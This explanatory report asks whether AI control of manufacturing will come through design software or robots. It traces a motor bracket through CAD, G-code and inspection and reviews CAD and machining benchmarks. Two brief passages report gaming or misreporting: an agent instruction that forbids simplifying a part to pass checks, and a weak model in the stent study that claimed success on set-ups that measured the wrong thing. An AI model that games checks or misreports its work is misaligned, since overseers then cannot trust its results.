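# Whether AI Control of Manufacturing Will Come Through Design Software or Robots

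## What does it mean for AI to control manufacturing?

AI-directed production is manufacturing in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides what a factory makes, or how, and issues the instructions. A person, a machine tool or a robot may do the physical work. AI could come to direct production in two ways. In the software route, an AI system designs parts and writes the programs that existing machine tools run. In the robot route, an AI system controls general-purpose robots, which do work that people now do by hand. The simplest way to compare the two is to follow a single part from order to finished product.

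### A bracket, from requirement to assembly

Suppose a company that builds packaging machines needs twenty metal brackets, each to hold a small electric motor on a machine's frame. An engineer starts by writing down the requirements: how heavy the motor is, where the frame already has bolt holes, and how much room there is around them. The only physical work at this stage may be measuring the frame.

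A mechanical engineer, often the same person, then models the bracket in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which describes a part's exact geometry. The bracket is L-shaped and will be cut from a solid block of aluminium. One leg has two holes for the bolts into the frame. The other has a round opening, 40 mm across, for a raised ring on the motor's face, and four small threaded holes around the opening for the motor's screws. Most CAD systems store a solid as a boundary representation, or B-rep, which describes the faces, edges and corner points that enclose the material and records how they connect. In a B-rep, the wall of the opening is an exact cylinder with an axis and a radius, so any program that reads the model can get the diameter directly. The supplier who will cut the bracket may use different software, so the engineer exports the model as a STEP file, a text file in an international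 standard format.

Besides the shape, the engineer has to specify tolerances, the deviations from the designed dimensions that are still acceptable, because no machine cuts an opening of exactly 40 mm. The opening might be allowed to measure anything from 40.000 to 40.025 mm. If it is any smaller, the ring will not go in, and if it is much larger, the motor will sit off-centre. The outer edges of the bracket touch nothing, so they can be out by 0.2 mm. The engineer gives the supplier the tolerances, threads and surface finish as notes on a drawing or as annotations in the model.

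The next step is process planning, which means choosing the operations, their order, the tools and the cutting settings. *MillBill* (2026), a paper on an AI system that produces milling programs, describes the usual order. The shop first cuts the reference faces from which it will measure everything else, then removes the bulk of the material, finishes the surfaces, makes the holes, and deburrs last. On an ordinary three-axis mill, with the cutter pointing down, the bracket needs three set-ups, or positions in which the machine holds the block. One is for cutting the L outline from the side, and the other two are for the holes in each leg. Drilling alone cannot hold a tolerance of 0.025 mm, so the planner adds a boring operation to bring the opening to size. The planner must also catch problems that the CAD model does not show. A cutter has a limited length and sits in a much wider holder,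 so it may be unable to reach a narrow recess even if the recess is visible from above. A round cutter that follows the L outline also leaves a rounded inner corner. If the design has a sharp corner there, the planner must find another approach or ask the engineer to change the part.

Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software turns the design and the planner's choices into a toolpath, the route the cutting tool follows. Another program, the post-processor, translates the toolpath into the language of a particular machine, commonly a version of G-code. In the line "G1 X3", an example from the documentation of the open-source machine controller LinuxCNC, "G1" commands a straight-line move and "X3" gives the X coordinate where the move ends. The bracket's programs, one for each set-up, consist mostly of lines like that. They have to suit the workshop as well as the part, because a toolpath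 that would cut the bracket to the right shape can still run the cutter into a clamp. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026), which deals with programs written by language models, includes the machine's travel limits, the raw stock and the fixtures among the facts a program must account for.

A CAM programmer usually does the process planning and programming, though the division of labour varies. *Machinists*, an entry in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists both working out the sequence of operations and programming the machines as machinists' tasks. Researchers have tried to automate process planning for decades, but according to *MillBill*, it still relies on human experts in practice.

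Somebody picks up the aluminium for the first time at this stage. It will be cut on a CNC (computer numerical control) machine, a machine tool such as a mill or lathe that follows a numerical program. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Metal and Plastic Machine Workers* describes a setter who installs the tools, uploads the program, often runs and inspects the first batch, and then hands the machine over to an operator. Somebody also has to fix the block in place with workholding, the clamps and fixtures that keep a part still during machining. O*NET's *Multiple Machine Tool Setters, Operators, and Tenders, Metal and Plastic* describes workers positioning stock against stops and securing it in chucks or fixtures. A vice is enough for the bracket. The setter also enters a few numbers that tell the controller where the block sits, and every later cut depends on them.

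The machine cuts without being guided by hand, while the operator watches, replaces dull tools and adjusts speeds. Between set-ups, the operator unclamps the part, turns it and clamps it again. The machine can log its positions and states as it cuts, and this log is the main information that cutting produces.

Milling leaves burrs, thin sharp ridges along the edges, which a machinist or operator removes with a file or scraper. A program can bevel some edges with a special cutter, which saves some of the handwork. A 2012 edition of the labour bureau's profile *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* lists deburring all surfaces among a machinist's duties. This step generates the least information of any, since its only result is that the bracket is no longer sharp.

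Then a machinist checks the opening with a bore gauge or a similar instrument, or an inspector puts the bracket on a measuring machine that touches it at many points. The result is an inspection report with a verdict of pass or fail. O*NET ranks working out dimensions and tolerances with instruments such as micrometers as a machinist's most important task. Even a simple part can generate many records. In *Design, Manufacturing, and Inspection Data for a Three-Component Assembly*, Hedberg, Sharp and colleagues (2019) published the records of a machined product of three parts, a joint project of the US standards institute NIST and the Manufacturing Technology Centre in Britain. The records include the CAD models, the machine programs for each operation, the machines' logs, and two rounds of inspection on twenty copies of a part, the first in the United States and the second on receipt in Coventry.

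Assembly is the last step. Following an engineer's instructions, a worker bolts the bracket to the frame, seats the motor's ring in the opening, tightens the screws and signs a build record. If the ring sticks, someone looks for the cause by working backwards through the inspection report, the clamping and the program, and may find that the designer chose a bad tolerance.

### Where the two routes enter

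The steps before somebody picks up the aluminium produce files and involve almost no physical work. The software route can take over any or all of these steps, which include the design, the process plan and the machine program. *MillBill* starts from a finished STEP file and ends with G-code, so a person must still have designed the part. Begg (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that C-Infinity, a Californian company, offers a product that turns CAD geometry into a manufacturing plan for the shop floor. Software can also write inspection plans and assembly instructions. It cannot put the block in the vice, and who or what does that work is a separate question.

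On the robot route, AI would control robots that do the manual work of loading, clamping, turning the part over, deburring, carrying and bolting. Robots already do some of this work. The International Federation of Robotics counts a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025 (IFR, 2026). Most are conventional robots, which repeat a scripted movement in a prepared workplace. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Such an arm could also load the bracket's vice if every block arrived in the same place and an engineer had programmed the movement, but this is rarely worth the trouble for twenty brackets.

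A general-purpose robot is meant to avoid that preparation by handling different objects and tasks without a new script for each. Developers usually train it by example. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. The model is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

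The two routes therefore take over different decisions. If a person designs the bracket and programs its machining, and a general-purpose robot loads, deburrs and mounts it, AI directs production only in a narrow sense, because it chooses how the arms move but not the bracket's shape or the cuts. If instead an AI system does the design and programming and a machinist clamps the part, AI has decided nearly everything about the bracket. A factory could also use both routes on the same part.

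Job counts give a rough idea of how unevenly the work is divided between programming machine tools and operating them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 28,300 CNC tool programmers in the United States in 2024, against 177,100 CNC tool operators. Its *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* counts 288,300 machinists in 2025, and many of them both program and operate machines. An AI system that replaced every full-time programmer would therefore affect a small share of the jobs but influence how a great many parts are made.

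### Automation without AI direction

A factory can be highly automated without AI directing any of it. Since 2001, FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controllers, has run a plant where robots build other robots, unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time. People decided in advance what those robots would build and how they would move. The mill that cuts the bracket also works by itself, but people made every decision in its program. Conversely, a machinist who follows a language model's plan, cut by cut, on a hand-cranked mill is taking part in AI-directed production with almost no automation.

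Ordinary CAM software is a harder case because it already computes every coordinate of the toolpath. It does not direct production in the sense meant here, since the programmer chooses the operation, the tool and the depth of cut, and the software calculates the toolpath from those choices. In *MillBill*, a language model makes these kinds of choices within limits that the software enforces, while conventional geometric algorithms calculate the coordinates and write the G-code. The system meets the definition because an AI makes choices that a programmer would otherwise make.

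### Three degrees of AI control

AI can take over manufacturing decisions to different degrees. At the lowest, AI proposes and a person decides. The programmer planning the bracket asks which cutter and speed would suit the opening, then chooses whether to use the answer. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (2026) describes systems that answer process-planning questions from machining documents, with numerical recommendations that a user can trace to their source. Strictly speaking, a person still directs production here, but the case belongs on the scale because a programmer who accepts every suggestion unread leaves most of the decisions to the AI.

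At the second degree, AI writes the complete design or program and a person approves it for the shop floor. The programmer now checks finished G-code instead of writing it, looking at a simulation of the cut and then either sending the program to the machine or sending it back. The value of this approval depends on whether the person has the time and skill to notice one wrong number among the many lines of code.

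At the third degree, AI writes the instructions and sends them out without human help or approval. It places the program in the machine's queue, or sends the STEP file to a supplier with an order. People may still be present, but the operator who clamps the block is then carrying out the AI system's instructions, perhaps without knowing where they came from.

A factory can have several degrees of AI control at once. For example, an engineer might make every decision about a bracket's shape, while the AI system's programs go to the mill after only a brief check. The scale also fits the robot route less well than the software route. A mill program is complete before cutting starts, so a person can review and release it. A VLA produces its movements during the work, in response to camera images, so a person can release the task ("deburr these twenty brackets") and stop the robot, but cannot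 approve the movements in advance.

This is one reason to separate the question of which route will come sooner from the question of which is easier to oversee. The timing depends on how well the systems work, what they cost, what equipment factories already own, and which degree of control is meant. Ease of oversight depends on whether someone can see what the AI system is about to do, recognise an error and stop it before it damages material or injures a worker. The route that comes sooner may not be the easier one to oversee. The answer to the oversight question can also change as the degree of control increases, because a company that goes from the second degree to the third removes the step at which a person would have looked at the program.

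## How well can AI design a part that works and can be made?

The software route starts with a design, which must pass four tests. For the motor bracket, the CAD model must first be valid geometry, meaning a closed solid whose faces meet and do not cut through one another. Second, its dimensions must be right, since a 40 mm ring will not fit in a 39 mm opening. Third, a shop must be able to make it. A round cutter cannot mill a perfectly sharp inner corner, even if every dimension of the bracket is right. Fourth, the bracket must do its job, which means holding the motor without bending under its weight.

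As of late 2026, the best AI systems usually produce valid solids, and they get the dimensions nearly right when they work from a drawing. Researchers have done much less testing of whether the parts can be made. As for whether the parts work, one study reports a large improvement to a medical implant, but people had first prepared the CAD model and decided what counted as better.

### Why a mesh is not an engineering model

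Many AI tools that turn text or a picture into a 3D object produce a mesh, a surface of flat triangles. A mesh is good enough for a video game and often for 3D printing, but it only approximates a curve. De Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026), in *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, had seven language models fill in a form with the dimensions of simple plates, boxes, cylinders and L-brackets, and an ordinary program built meshes from the forms. Four of the models produced a mesh for 96 of the 97 parts and scored about 0.89 out of 1, so they handled simple shapes well. But the program cut each hole in a plate as a 96-sided polygon. If it cut the bracket's 40 mm opening that way, opposite sides would be 39.979 mm apart, below the lower limit of 40.000 mm.

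More triangles would shrink that error, but the mesh would still contain no cylinder. CAM software could not read an axis and a diameter from it, and an engineer could not change the opening to 42 mm by editing one number. A B-rep gives CAM software the axis and diameter, but only partly solves the editing problem. *Zero-to-CAD* (Ataei, Askari and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Autodesk, points out that a B-rep records the finished shape but not its construction history, the sequence of operations and parameters that produced it. With a good history, an engineer can enter a larger motor diameter and the screw holes around the opening move outwards to match.

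The history also records some of the designer's reasons. *Text-To-CAD Is Getting More Real, But It's Not There Yet* (2026), an article on the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, argues that intent is the main thing missing from AI-generated models. Intent here covers which dimensions matter, which features depend on others, and how somebody will make and assemble the part.

### How AI systems generate CAD models

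One method imitates a common way of modelling by hand, sketching a flat outline and then extruding it (pulling it into a solid). DeepCAD, a system from 2021, learned from about 178,000 human designs to generate a sequence of these commands with their numerical values. The result is editable, but the commands can produce only a limited range of shapes. An L-shaped outline and some circular cuts give most of the bracket, but the commands can't make a coil spring or many of the fillets (rounded edges) and chamfers (bevelled edges) on ordinary machine parts.

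Language models can avoid that limit by writing CAD programs. CadQuery and build123d let a Python program construct a solid, and FeatureScript does a similar job inside the CAD product Onshape. A program for the bracket would set the opening's diameter as a named value, extrude the L, cut the opening and space four screw holes around it. A geometry kernel, the software that computes exact solids, then runs the program and exports a STEP file. A person can read and edit the program. But a language model that writes the code in one pass has to get the shape right without seeing it.

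Mike Haley, who leads Autodesk's research group, thinks this difficulty is fundamental. In *The next stage in 3D design is here*, he compares a language model using CAD software to a plumber who has read every book on plumbing but never touched a pipe. Autodesk is instead building what it calls neural CAD, neural networks that learn from real CAD objects to generate B-rep geometry directly. According to *neural CAD*, a trade-press article in DEVELOP3D, one network represents faces and edges as grids of points and learns to take apart and rebuild them and their connections. A second handles parts with flat surfaces and clearly defined edges. Ataei and colleagues note that methods that generate B-reps directly have generally produced no construction history, but Haley expects neural CAD to supply one for some tasks. He gives no test scores for neural CAD.

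Another answer to the plumber objection is to let the language model check its work. An agent is a language model that works through many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. In Zero-to-CAD, the agent gets a short description of a part and writes a CadQuery program. A tool runs the program and returns measurements of the solid and any error messages. If something failed, the agent can look up the CadQuery documentation, revise the code and run it again, with up to ten turns per attempt. The tool accepts only a single connected solid that has at least seven faces and exports without errors. The instructions forbid the agent from simplifying a part to pass these checks, since it could otherwise delete whatever caused the failure. Autodesk's researchers used the loop to produce about a million CAD programs, mainly as training data for other models.

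This can work even if the agent's spatial reasoning is imperfect, because the kernel computes the geometry and returns the results. The agent still has to check the right properties of the resulting part.

### Errors in one-pass designs

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 show what goes wrong without such a loop. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) contains 17,900 CadQuery programs for 106 families of industrial parts. The models tested, which included GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (all since superseded), were given four views of a part and asked to write a program that would recreate it.

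Some errors were missed details. GPT-5.3 got the body of a hexagonal bolt right but left out the thread and the chamfer on its head. Others came from choosing the wrong operation. When asked for a twisted bracket, a model produced two brackets at right angles, and its program contained no twist. Another error was in a coil spring made to a German standard, which requires the end coils to flatten so that the spring can stand on them. The model used the correct helical operation but spaced the coils evenly to the end, so an engineer would reject the part even though it looks like a spring to most people.

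Zhang and colleagues also asked models the same numerical questions about parts shown either as pictures or as CAD programs. The best model scored 0.587 with pictures and 0.838 with CAD programs, so a large part of the difficulty was in interpreting the pictures.

*CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on 18,000 shapes and separated their errors by shape complexity, input type and measure of success. One measure was volume overlap, which is the volume that the generated and correct solids share divided by the total volume they cover together. Given a single grey picture, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overlap of the general-purpose models, at 0.412, and about 80% of its programs produced a valid shape, compared with 51% for GPT-5.4. A specialised system called CADFit reached an overlap of 0.859, but its input was an exact mesh of the part. The overlap of another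 specialised system, CADEvolve, fell from 0.707 to 0.130 when the researchers added noise to the mesh.

Overlap can make a design look better than it is. For example, a gear without teeth still fills most of the space of a complete gear. When Doris and colleagues measured how closely the surfaces matched, Opus 4.7 scored only 0.108.

These figures are weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. The models are at least a generation old, and CADBench gave them no tools and no chance to correct themselves. A single picture also doesn't show the back of the part or its dimensions, so no engineer could have done the job reliably either.

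### CAD-from-Code: agents with drawings and tools

A test from November 2026 comes closer to engineering work. *CAD-from-Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents dimensioned drawings, a computer with CAD libraries and up to three hours for each of 85 tasks. In 44 tasks, the agent had to rebuild a part from its drawing as a STEP file. In another 28, it received a finished model and had to fill in the numbers blanked out on the drawing. The remaining 13 were assemblies. Software generated each task and its answer from the same recipe, and fixed programs rather than an AI model scored the results.

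| Language model | Overall | Part from drawing | Assembly | Missing dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.727 | 0.742 | 0.688 | 0.750 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.653 | 0.818 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.649 | 0.891 | 0.295 | 0.760 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.569 | 0.644 | 0.581 | 0.482 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.367 | 0.631 | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 0.293 | 0.326 | 0.354 | 0.198 |

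The parts were synthetic, but the six models ranked similarly on 63 expert-designed parts. Of the 15 pairs of models, 13 were in the same order on both sets.

The score for rebuilding a part from its drawing is:

score = v × (0.4 × shape + 0.4 × interfaces + 0.2 × topology)

Here v is 1 if the file contains a valid solid and 0 if it does not, so an invalid file scores zero. Shape is the average of the volume overlap and a measure of how well the two surfaces match. For interfaces, the places where the part meets other parts, the scoring program checks small regions that must contain material or be empty, such as the inside of a screw hole. It groups these regions by function, takes the lowest region score in each group and averages those scores. Topology compares the number of separate pieces, through-holes and enclosed voids. For each count, the program adds one to both numbers, divides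 the smaller by the larger and squares the result. It then multiplies the three results together.

Gemini 4 Argon's average of 0.891 does not mean that 89% of its parts were usable, because a flawed part can still score high. Suppose an agent rebuilds the bracket perfectly except that it forgets one of the four screw holes. The shape barely changes, so the shape score might be 0.99. If the frame bolts, the motor opening and the screws form three groups, the screw group scores 0 and the interface score is 0.67. The bracket has six through-holes instead of seven, so the topology score is (7/8)², or 0.77. The total is about 0.82, even though the bracket cannot take the motor's fourth screw.

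The scoring also allows larger errors than a machine shop would. Two surface points count as matching if they lie within 0.5% of the part's diagonal of each other. On a bracket with a 120 mm diagonal, that is 0.6 mm, or 24 times the 0.025 mm range allowed for the opening. The interface checks are stricter, and the task with missing dimensions requires lengths to be correct within 0.01 mm, but that task tests whether an agent can read dimensions off an existing model. The benchmark has eight kinds of annotation, none of which is a tolerance, so it does not test whether an agent knows which dimensions need tight tolerances.

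Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on single parts but fifth on assemblies, partly because the assemblies are so large. They contain an average of 262 components, including screws and other fasteners, and 371 connections between them. The agent has to position every component, declare how the components connect, and deliver both a STEP file and a separate file describing the assembly. When Gemini finished, its reasoning about positions and gear meshing was detailed. In some runs, however, it kept analysing local details and never completed the files, and missing files score zero. GPT-6.1 Sol, which ranked first on assemblies, was better at carrying a layout change through to everything that depended on it.

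The comparison is imperfect because Gemini ran in different agent software from the other five models, and each model had only one attempt per task. With only 13 assemblies, a few unfinished runs lower the average a lot. The 0.295 therefore reflects both poor assembly and unfinished runs, which the published averages do not separate.

An agent checking its own work will tend to miss an error if the check relies on the same misreading as the design. In one reconstruction, the agent misread the drawing and modelled a shaft as solid. It then tested the model by probing for material at points it had chosen on the assumption that the shaft was solid, so the wrong shaft passed. Li and colleagues conclude that more local checks are not enough by themselves.

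### Could a shop make it?

All of these benchmarks test whether the geometry is valid, but none tests whether a shop could make the part. BenchCAD shows parts scaled to a standard size and ignores scale in its scoring, so it tests proportions rather than dimensions, while CAD-from-Code keeps the real size.

Whether a part can be made depends on the process. In Fabbaloo's example of a plastic enclosure, a version for 3D printing should avoid steep overhangs, while a version for injection moulding needs walls of even thickness and slightly sloping sides so that it will come out of the mould. A user can put such rules in the prompt, but then the user has done the manufacturing engineer's thinking. Ataei and colleagues left these rules out of their checks because they vary with the process and the material, and checking them on a million parts would need fast software for each process. Their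 prompts encouraged features such as accessible faces, but the team did not check whether the parts had them.

*AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) applies one design rule for 3D printing with melted plastic, using a birdhouse as the demonstration part. Each printed layer needs something under it, so surfaces that lean out more than about 45° tend to sag. The system reads a STEP file, finds the overhanging faces with ordinary geometry and passes a description of the part to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommends turning or reshaping it. Software makes the changes, and a second AI model, GPT-4o, looks at pictures of the result. The system then produces a revised STEP file and a report of what changed and why.

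Milling has more rules than that. A process planner would run into them when preparing the program, a job that *MillBill* tries to automate, and could send back a design that can't be milled. Manufacturability is therefore less of a barrier than the lack of benchmarks might suggest, but a design that scores well may still fail at the next step.

### Redesigning a stent

It is easier to test whether a part suits its purpose if a simulation can replace real use. Some newer benchmarks do this. Li and colleagues list CAD-bench, which simulates gear trains, and CADEngBench, which calculates how parts respond to loads. The most detailed evidence comes from a single medical device.

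Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The stent is made of zigzag rings, and a balloon expands it inside the vessel. Expansion strains the metal most at the crowns, the bends of the zigzag, and too much strain there damages the stent. The agent had to lower this strain while keeping the expanded stent as wide inside as before. The new design could use only slightly more metal and shorten only slightly more as it expanded.

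The CAD model had about 1,650 adjustable values, from the width of the struts to small bumps on the edges of individual crowns. The agent could run up to fifteen simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. It proposed up to three designs at a time as short text files. Ordinary software built each design in CAD, simulated its expansion and gave it a score. The agent then read the results and wrote its own code to analyse them. No person intervened during the run.

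The goal was to reduce the 90th percentile of strain across the stent's 60 crowns, a level that only the six most strained crowns exceed. The language model cut it by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, with model calls that cost $19.44. Tosca, an industrial program that optimises shapes by moving the surface in small steps, cut it by 10% from the same start with the same number of simulations. When Tosca started from an early fix by the language model, it ended 20% below the original. Starostina and colleagues say that an expert might get better results from Tosca with other settings.

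Several features of the set-up made the task easier for the agent. The results used the same names as the design files, so when the strain at a crown was high, the agent could tell which values could change it. The CAD model came with permitted ranges and rules, so the agent did not have to create a valid solid from scratch each time, and it could check a proposal before using up a simulation on it. It could also write a program to set hundreds of values together. Most of its designs gave whole families of crowns the same shape, which left only 27 to 40 numbers to choose.

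The agent used the simulations as well as its general knowledge of stents. When the researchers swapped the strain results between crowns, it stopped aiming its corrections at the crowns actually under the most strain. This control had only two continuations for each version of the results.

A clear objective helped because it let the agent judge which of two designs was better, but people had to write it carefully. In early trials, some of the model's proposals made the stent longer. A longer stent that shortens by the same number of millimetres shortens by a smaller percentage, so a percentage limit would have rewarded a change with no benefit. The researchers therefore set the limit in millimetres. They also wrote the simulation set-up themselves. When language models had to write one for a simple bar in a separate test, the weakest model reported success after accepting set-ups that measured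 the wrong thing.

All the evidence for the new stent comes from simulation. The simulation that guided the agent left out crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto the balloon. An earlier design by the same agent, whose objective was 25% lower than the original stent's, went through a fuller simulation that included crimping and damage. Its crowns were 14% less strained than the original's on the same measure, and its most damaged spot had 63% less damage at full expansion. But it needed about 16% more force to crimp, and damage passed a critical level in slightly more of its metal.

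It is also unclear how far the result extends to other parts. The stent result comes from only two runs of one language model. Someone has to program a new set of adjustable values for every part, which may be worth weeks of work for a stent made in large numbers. It probably isn't for twenty brackets, just as it is rarely worth programming a conventional robot to load them. A bracket may not need a language model anyway, since a standard optimisation method was competitive with the language models on a simplified problem with only four adjustable values.

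### What companies can buy

Commercial CAD products offer less than the research systems. Autodesk's Fusion, which combines CAD and CAM, includes a chat assistant. *Autodesk Assistant Enters a New Era* (Krenisky, 2026) announced in March that the assistant could turn plain-language requests into actions in the software, and an April update let it run scripts. In October, it gained the ability to update component properties and edit quantities and estimated costs in the bill of materials, the list of everything that goes into a product (Autodesk, *2026 Release Notes*, 2026). These functions save clerical work but don't change the part's shape.

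Generating a part's shape from a prompt is mostly still a plan. Autodesk's *Fusion Roadmap 2026* says the company is "working toward" turning prompts into editable geometry. DEVELOP3D shows Fusion producing an air fryer from the prompt "Generate an air fryer", but the neural CAD feature that Haley describes as already released, AutoConstrain, only adds dimensions and geometric constraints to sketches. In September, Autodesk (2026) previewed more agents for its design products.

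Other vendors are cautious too. In June, Fabbaloo reported that the AI features in Siemens NX and SOLIDWORKS mostly helped with search, selection, sketches and documentation. Zoo, a smaller company, had gone further with a product that turns a conversation into a CAD program and then into B-rep geometry. For the most advanced practical set-up, Fabbaloo recommends an agent that writes in a CAD language, with a human designer to review the geometry and separate checks for the manufacturing process. That would put AI at the second degree of control, where it produces the complete design and a person decides whether to use it.

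## How well can AI write the instructions that run a machine tool?

A STEP file gives the bracket's exact shape, but a mill needs programs that tell it where to move. AI systems can now produce such programs with few errors for many parts, at least in simulation. In a test from November 2026, a language model and conventional CAM software together left 97.4% of the surface of 100 parts within 0.1 mm of the design. The conventional software reached 97.0% on its own, so the language model added only 0.4 percentage points. Agents did far worse when they had to operate professional CAM packages themselves, and the best completed about one task in eight.

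### A program for one hole

The program below drills one of the bolt holes for attaching the bracket to the frame. The hole is 6.6 mm wide and goes through a leg 10 mm thick. The zero point is a top corner of the block, and positive Z points up.

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `G21 G90 G17` | Sets the units to millimetres, measures every position from the zero point, and makes X and Y the working plane |
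| `G54` | Loads the position of the block that the setter stored in the controller |
| `T3 M6` | Fits tool 3, the 6.6 mm drill |
| `S3000 M3` | Turns the spindle clockwise at 3,000 revolutions a minute |
| `G0 G43 H3 Z50` | Applies the stored length of tool 3 and moves its tip to 50 mm above the block |
| `G0 X20 Y15` | Moves at full speed to a point above the hole |
| `G0 Z5` | Comes down at full speed to 5 mm above the block |
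| `G1 Z-12 F300` | Drills to 12 mm below the surface at 300 mm a minute |
| `G0 Z50` | Pulls the drill out |
| `M30` | Ends the program |

The drill goes 2 mm deeper than the leg is thick because its tip is a cone and its full width has to come out on the far side.

One wrong sign can ruin the part. If the seventh line read `G0 Z-5`, the machine would push the drill into solid aluminium at full speed and probably break the drill. With `X-20` instead of `X20`, the drill would come down outside the block and might hit the vice.

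A wrong offset can do the same damage even when every line of the program is right. Suppose the stored length of tool 3 is 10 mm too short. The tip is then 10 mm lower than the controller assumes, and `G0 Z5` again drives it 5 mm into the metal. If the stored position of the block is 1 mm out, the machine drills a clean, round hole 1 mm away from where the frame's bolt has to go. In all of these cases the program is valid G-code, so the controller will usually run it.

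Turning the block over adds another source of error, because each set-up has its own axes and whoever writes the program has to convert the part's coordinates into them. A flipped sign in that conversion mirrors the hole pattern.

### Writing coordinates or choosing operations

An AI system can write lines like these directly, but a capable agent usually writes a Python program that reads the STEP file and computes the toolpath. Either way, every coordinate and offset depends on what the language model writes, and a real part may need many thousands of them.

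Alternatively, the model can choose the operations ("drill this hole with tool 3 at this speed") and leave the coordinates to CAM software. It can still pick the wrong drill, but it can't write a wrong coordinate such as `Z-5`.

3D printing divides the work in the same way. The user decides which way up to print the part, and a program called a slicer cuts the model into layers and computes the nozzle's path. Some researchers are trying to skip the geometric software here too. George and colleagues cite Image2Gcode, a 2026 system that generates printer code from an image.

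### How MillBill turns a part into programs

*MillBill* describes a system that starts from a STEP file, the shape of the raw stock, the material and any drawing notes about threads and fits. It plans for a three-axis mill with a library of 75 cutters. The mill can approach the part from six directions if somebody turns the part over between set-ups.

A neural network called AAGNet sorts the part's faces into features such as holes, pockets and slots. Ordinary software reads the features' dimensions from the B-rep, so the bracket's motor opening comes out as a through-hole exactly 40 mm wide. The language model reads the drawing notes, and the system matches each note to a feature by type, size and location. If a note specifies a tight enough tolerance, the system adds a reaming or boring operation to the plan.

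**Choice of set-ups.** The system then works out what the available cutters can reach from each direction, allowing for their wider holders. The test for each spot is:

highest nearby point of the part − height of the spot ≤ usable length of the cutter

"Nearby" means within the holder's radius minus the cutter's radius. MillBill assumes a holder 40 mm wide, so for a 6 mm cutter the distance is 20 − 3 = 17 mm. Suppose the bracket lies on one leg and the other stands 60 mm above it. A cutter with 30 mm of usable length cannot finish the strip of the lower leg within 17 mm of the upright one, because the holder would hit the upright leg. The same cutter has a clear path from the side, where the L outline is open. The system starts with the direction that reaches the most unwanted metal and adds others until they would reach little more. It plans each later set-up on the simulated block left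 by the earlier ones.

**Operations and tools.** Conventional software drafts a plan that follows standard shop practice, with cutting speeds from a physical model. The language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then revises this draft. It is an open model small enough for a company to run on its own computers, so confidential designs can stay in-house. The language model looks up machining rules and notes conflicts, such as a hole too deep for its width. Next it edits the order of operations, and software moves any step that breaks a firm rule, such as finishing before roughing. Finally, the language model edits the cutters, speeds, feeds and depths of cut. It can only choose cutters in the library, and the software keeps speeds and feeds within the machine's limits.

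FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program with CAM functions, computes some of the toolpaths, and MillBill's geometric routines compute the rest. These routines raise the tool in any move that would cut into the finished part. FreeCAD's post-processor then writes the G-code.

**Simulated cutting.** A simulator reads every move in the G-code and works out which metal the cutter would remove. A separate check flags dangerous moves, including full-speed moves below the top of the stock, such as the `G0 Z-5` above.

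Software compares the simulated part with the design and traces each error to a feature and an operation. It makes simple repairs itself, for instance by adding a pass with a smaller cutter. The language model receives the remaining errors and picks fixes from a fixed list, such as changing a tool or dropping a deburring pass. The system tries at most three versions and keeps the best. On one part, the first version gouged 7.5% of the surface, cutting into metal that should have stayed. The model removed the deburring operation, and the second version had no gouges and 99.9% of the surface within tolerance. That program still skipped the planned fillet milling, because the software could not generate a toolpath for it.

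The whole process takes about 16 minutes per part, of which planning takes 1.4.

### Results on 100 parts

The simulator also produces the score. It places 600,000 sample points on the surface of the design and looks a short way outwards and inwards from each. If there is metal at all four distances it checks on the outside, up to the tolerance, the point has excess metal. If there is no metal at any of the four distances on the inside, the point is gouged. The accuracy at a tolerance τ is:

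Acc(τ) = Σ aᵢgᵢ ÷ Σ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the area that point i represents, and gᵢ is 1 if the point has neither fault and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of the surface area with neither fault.

The test parts came from GrabCAD, a library where engineers share CAD models. They ranged from 5 mm to 1.84 m in length, and 90 of them needed more than one set-up. The researchers included only parts that three-axis cutters could reach almost completely. For comparison, they gave the same jobs to three agents that wrote their own geometry code and G-code.

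| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Gouged | Excess metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.54% | 2.1% |
| MillBill without the language model | 97.0% | 0.77% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.50% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.76% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% | 38.99% | 53.5% |

The bottom row shows how much a smaller model gains from not having to write the coordinates. Qwen3.8-27B produced usable code for only 82 parts. The uncut blocks for those parts would have scored 10.6%, because some of their faces already lie where the finished parts' faces should, and the model's average was worse than that. The same model was part of the best system when it was used inside MillBill.

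MillBill's advantage over the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, is much less clear. The Astra and Opus 5.5 agents had a budget of $2 per part and got no feedback from the simulator. They mostly made errors that a simulation exposes at once, in tool offsets and in converting coordinates for set-ups from the side. MillBill's first versions, before any rebuilding, averaged 95.6%, only 1.3 points above Astra. At a tighter tolerance of 0.05 mm, Astra was slightly ahead, with 90.2% against 89.3%.

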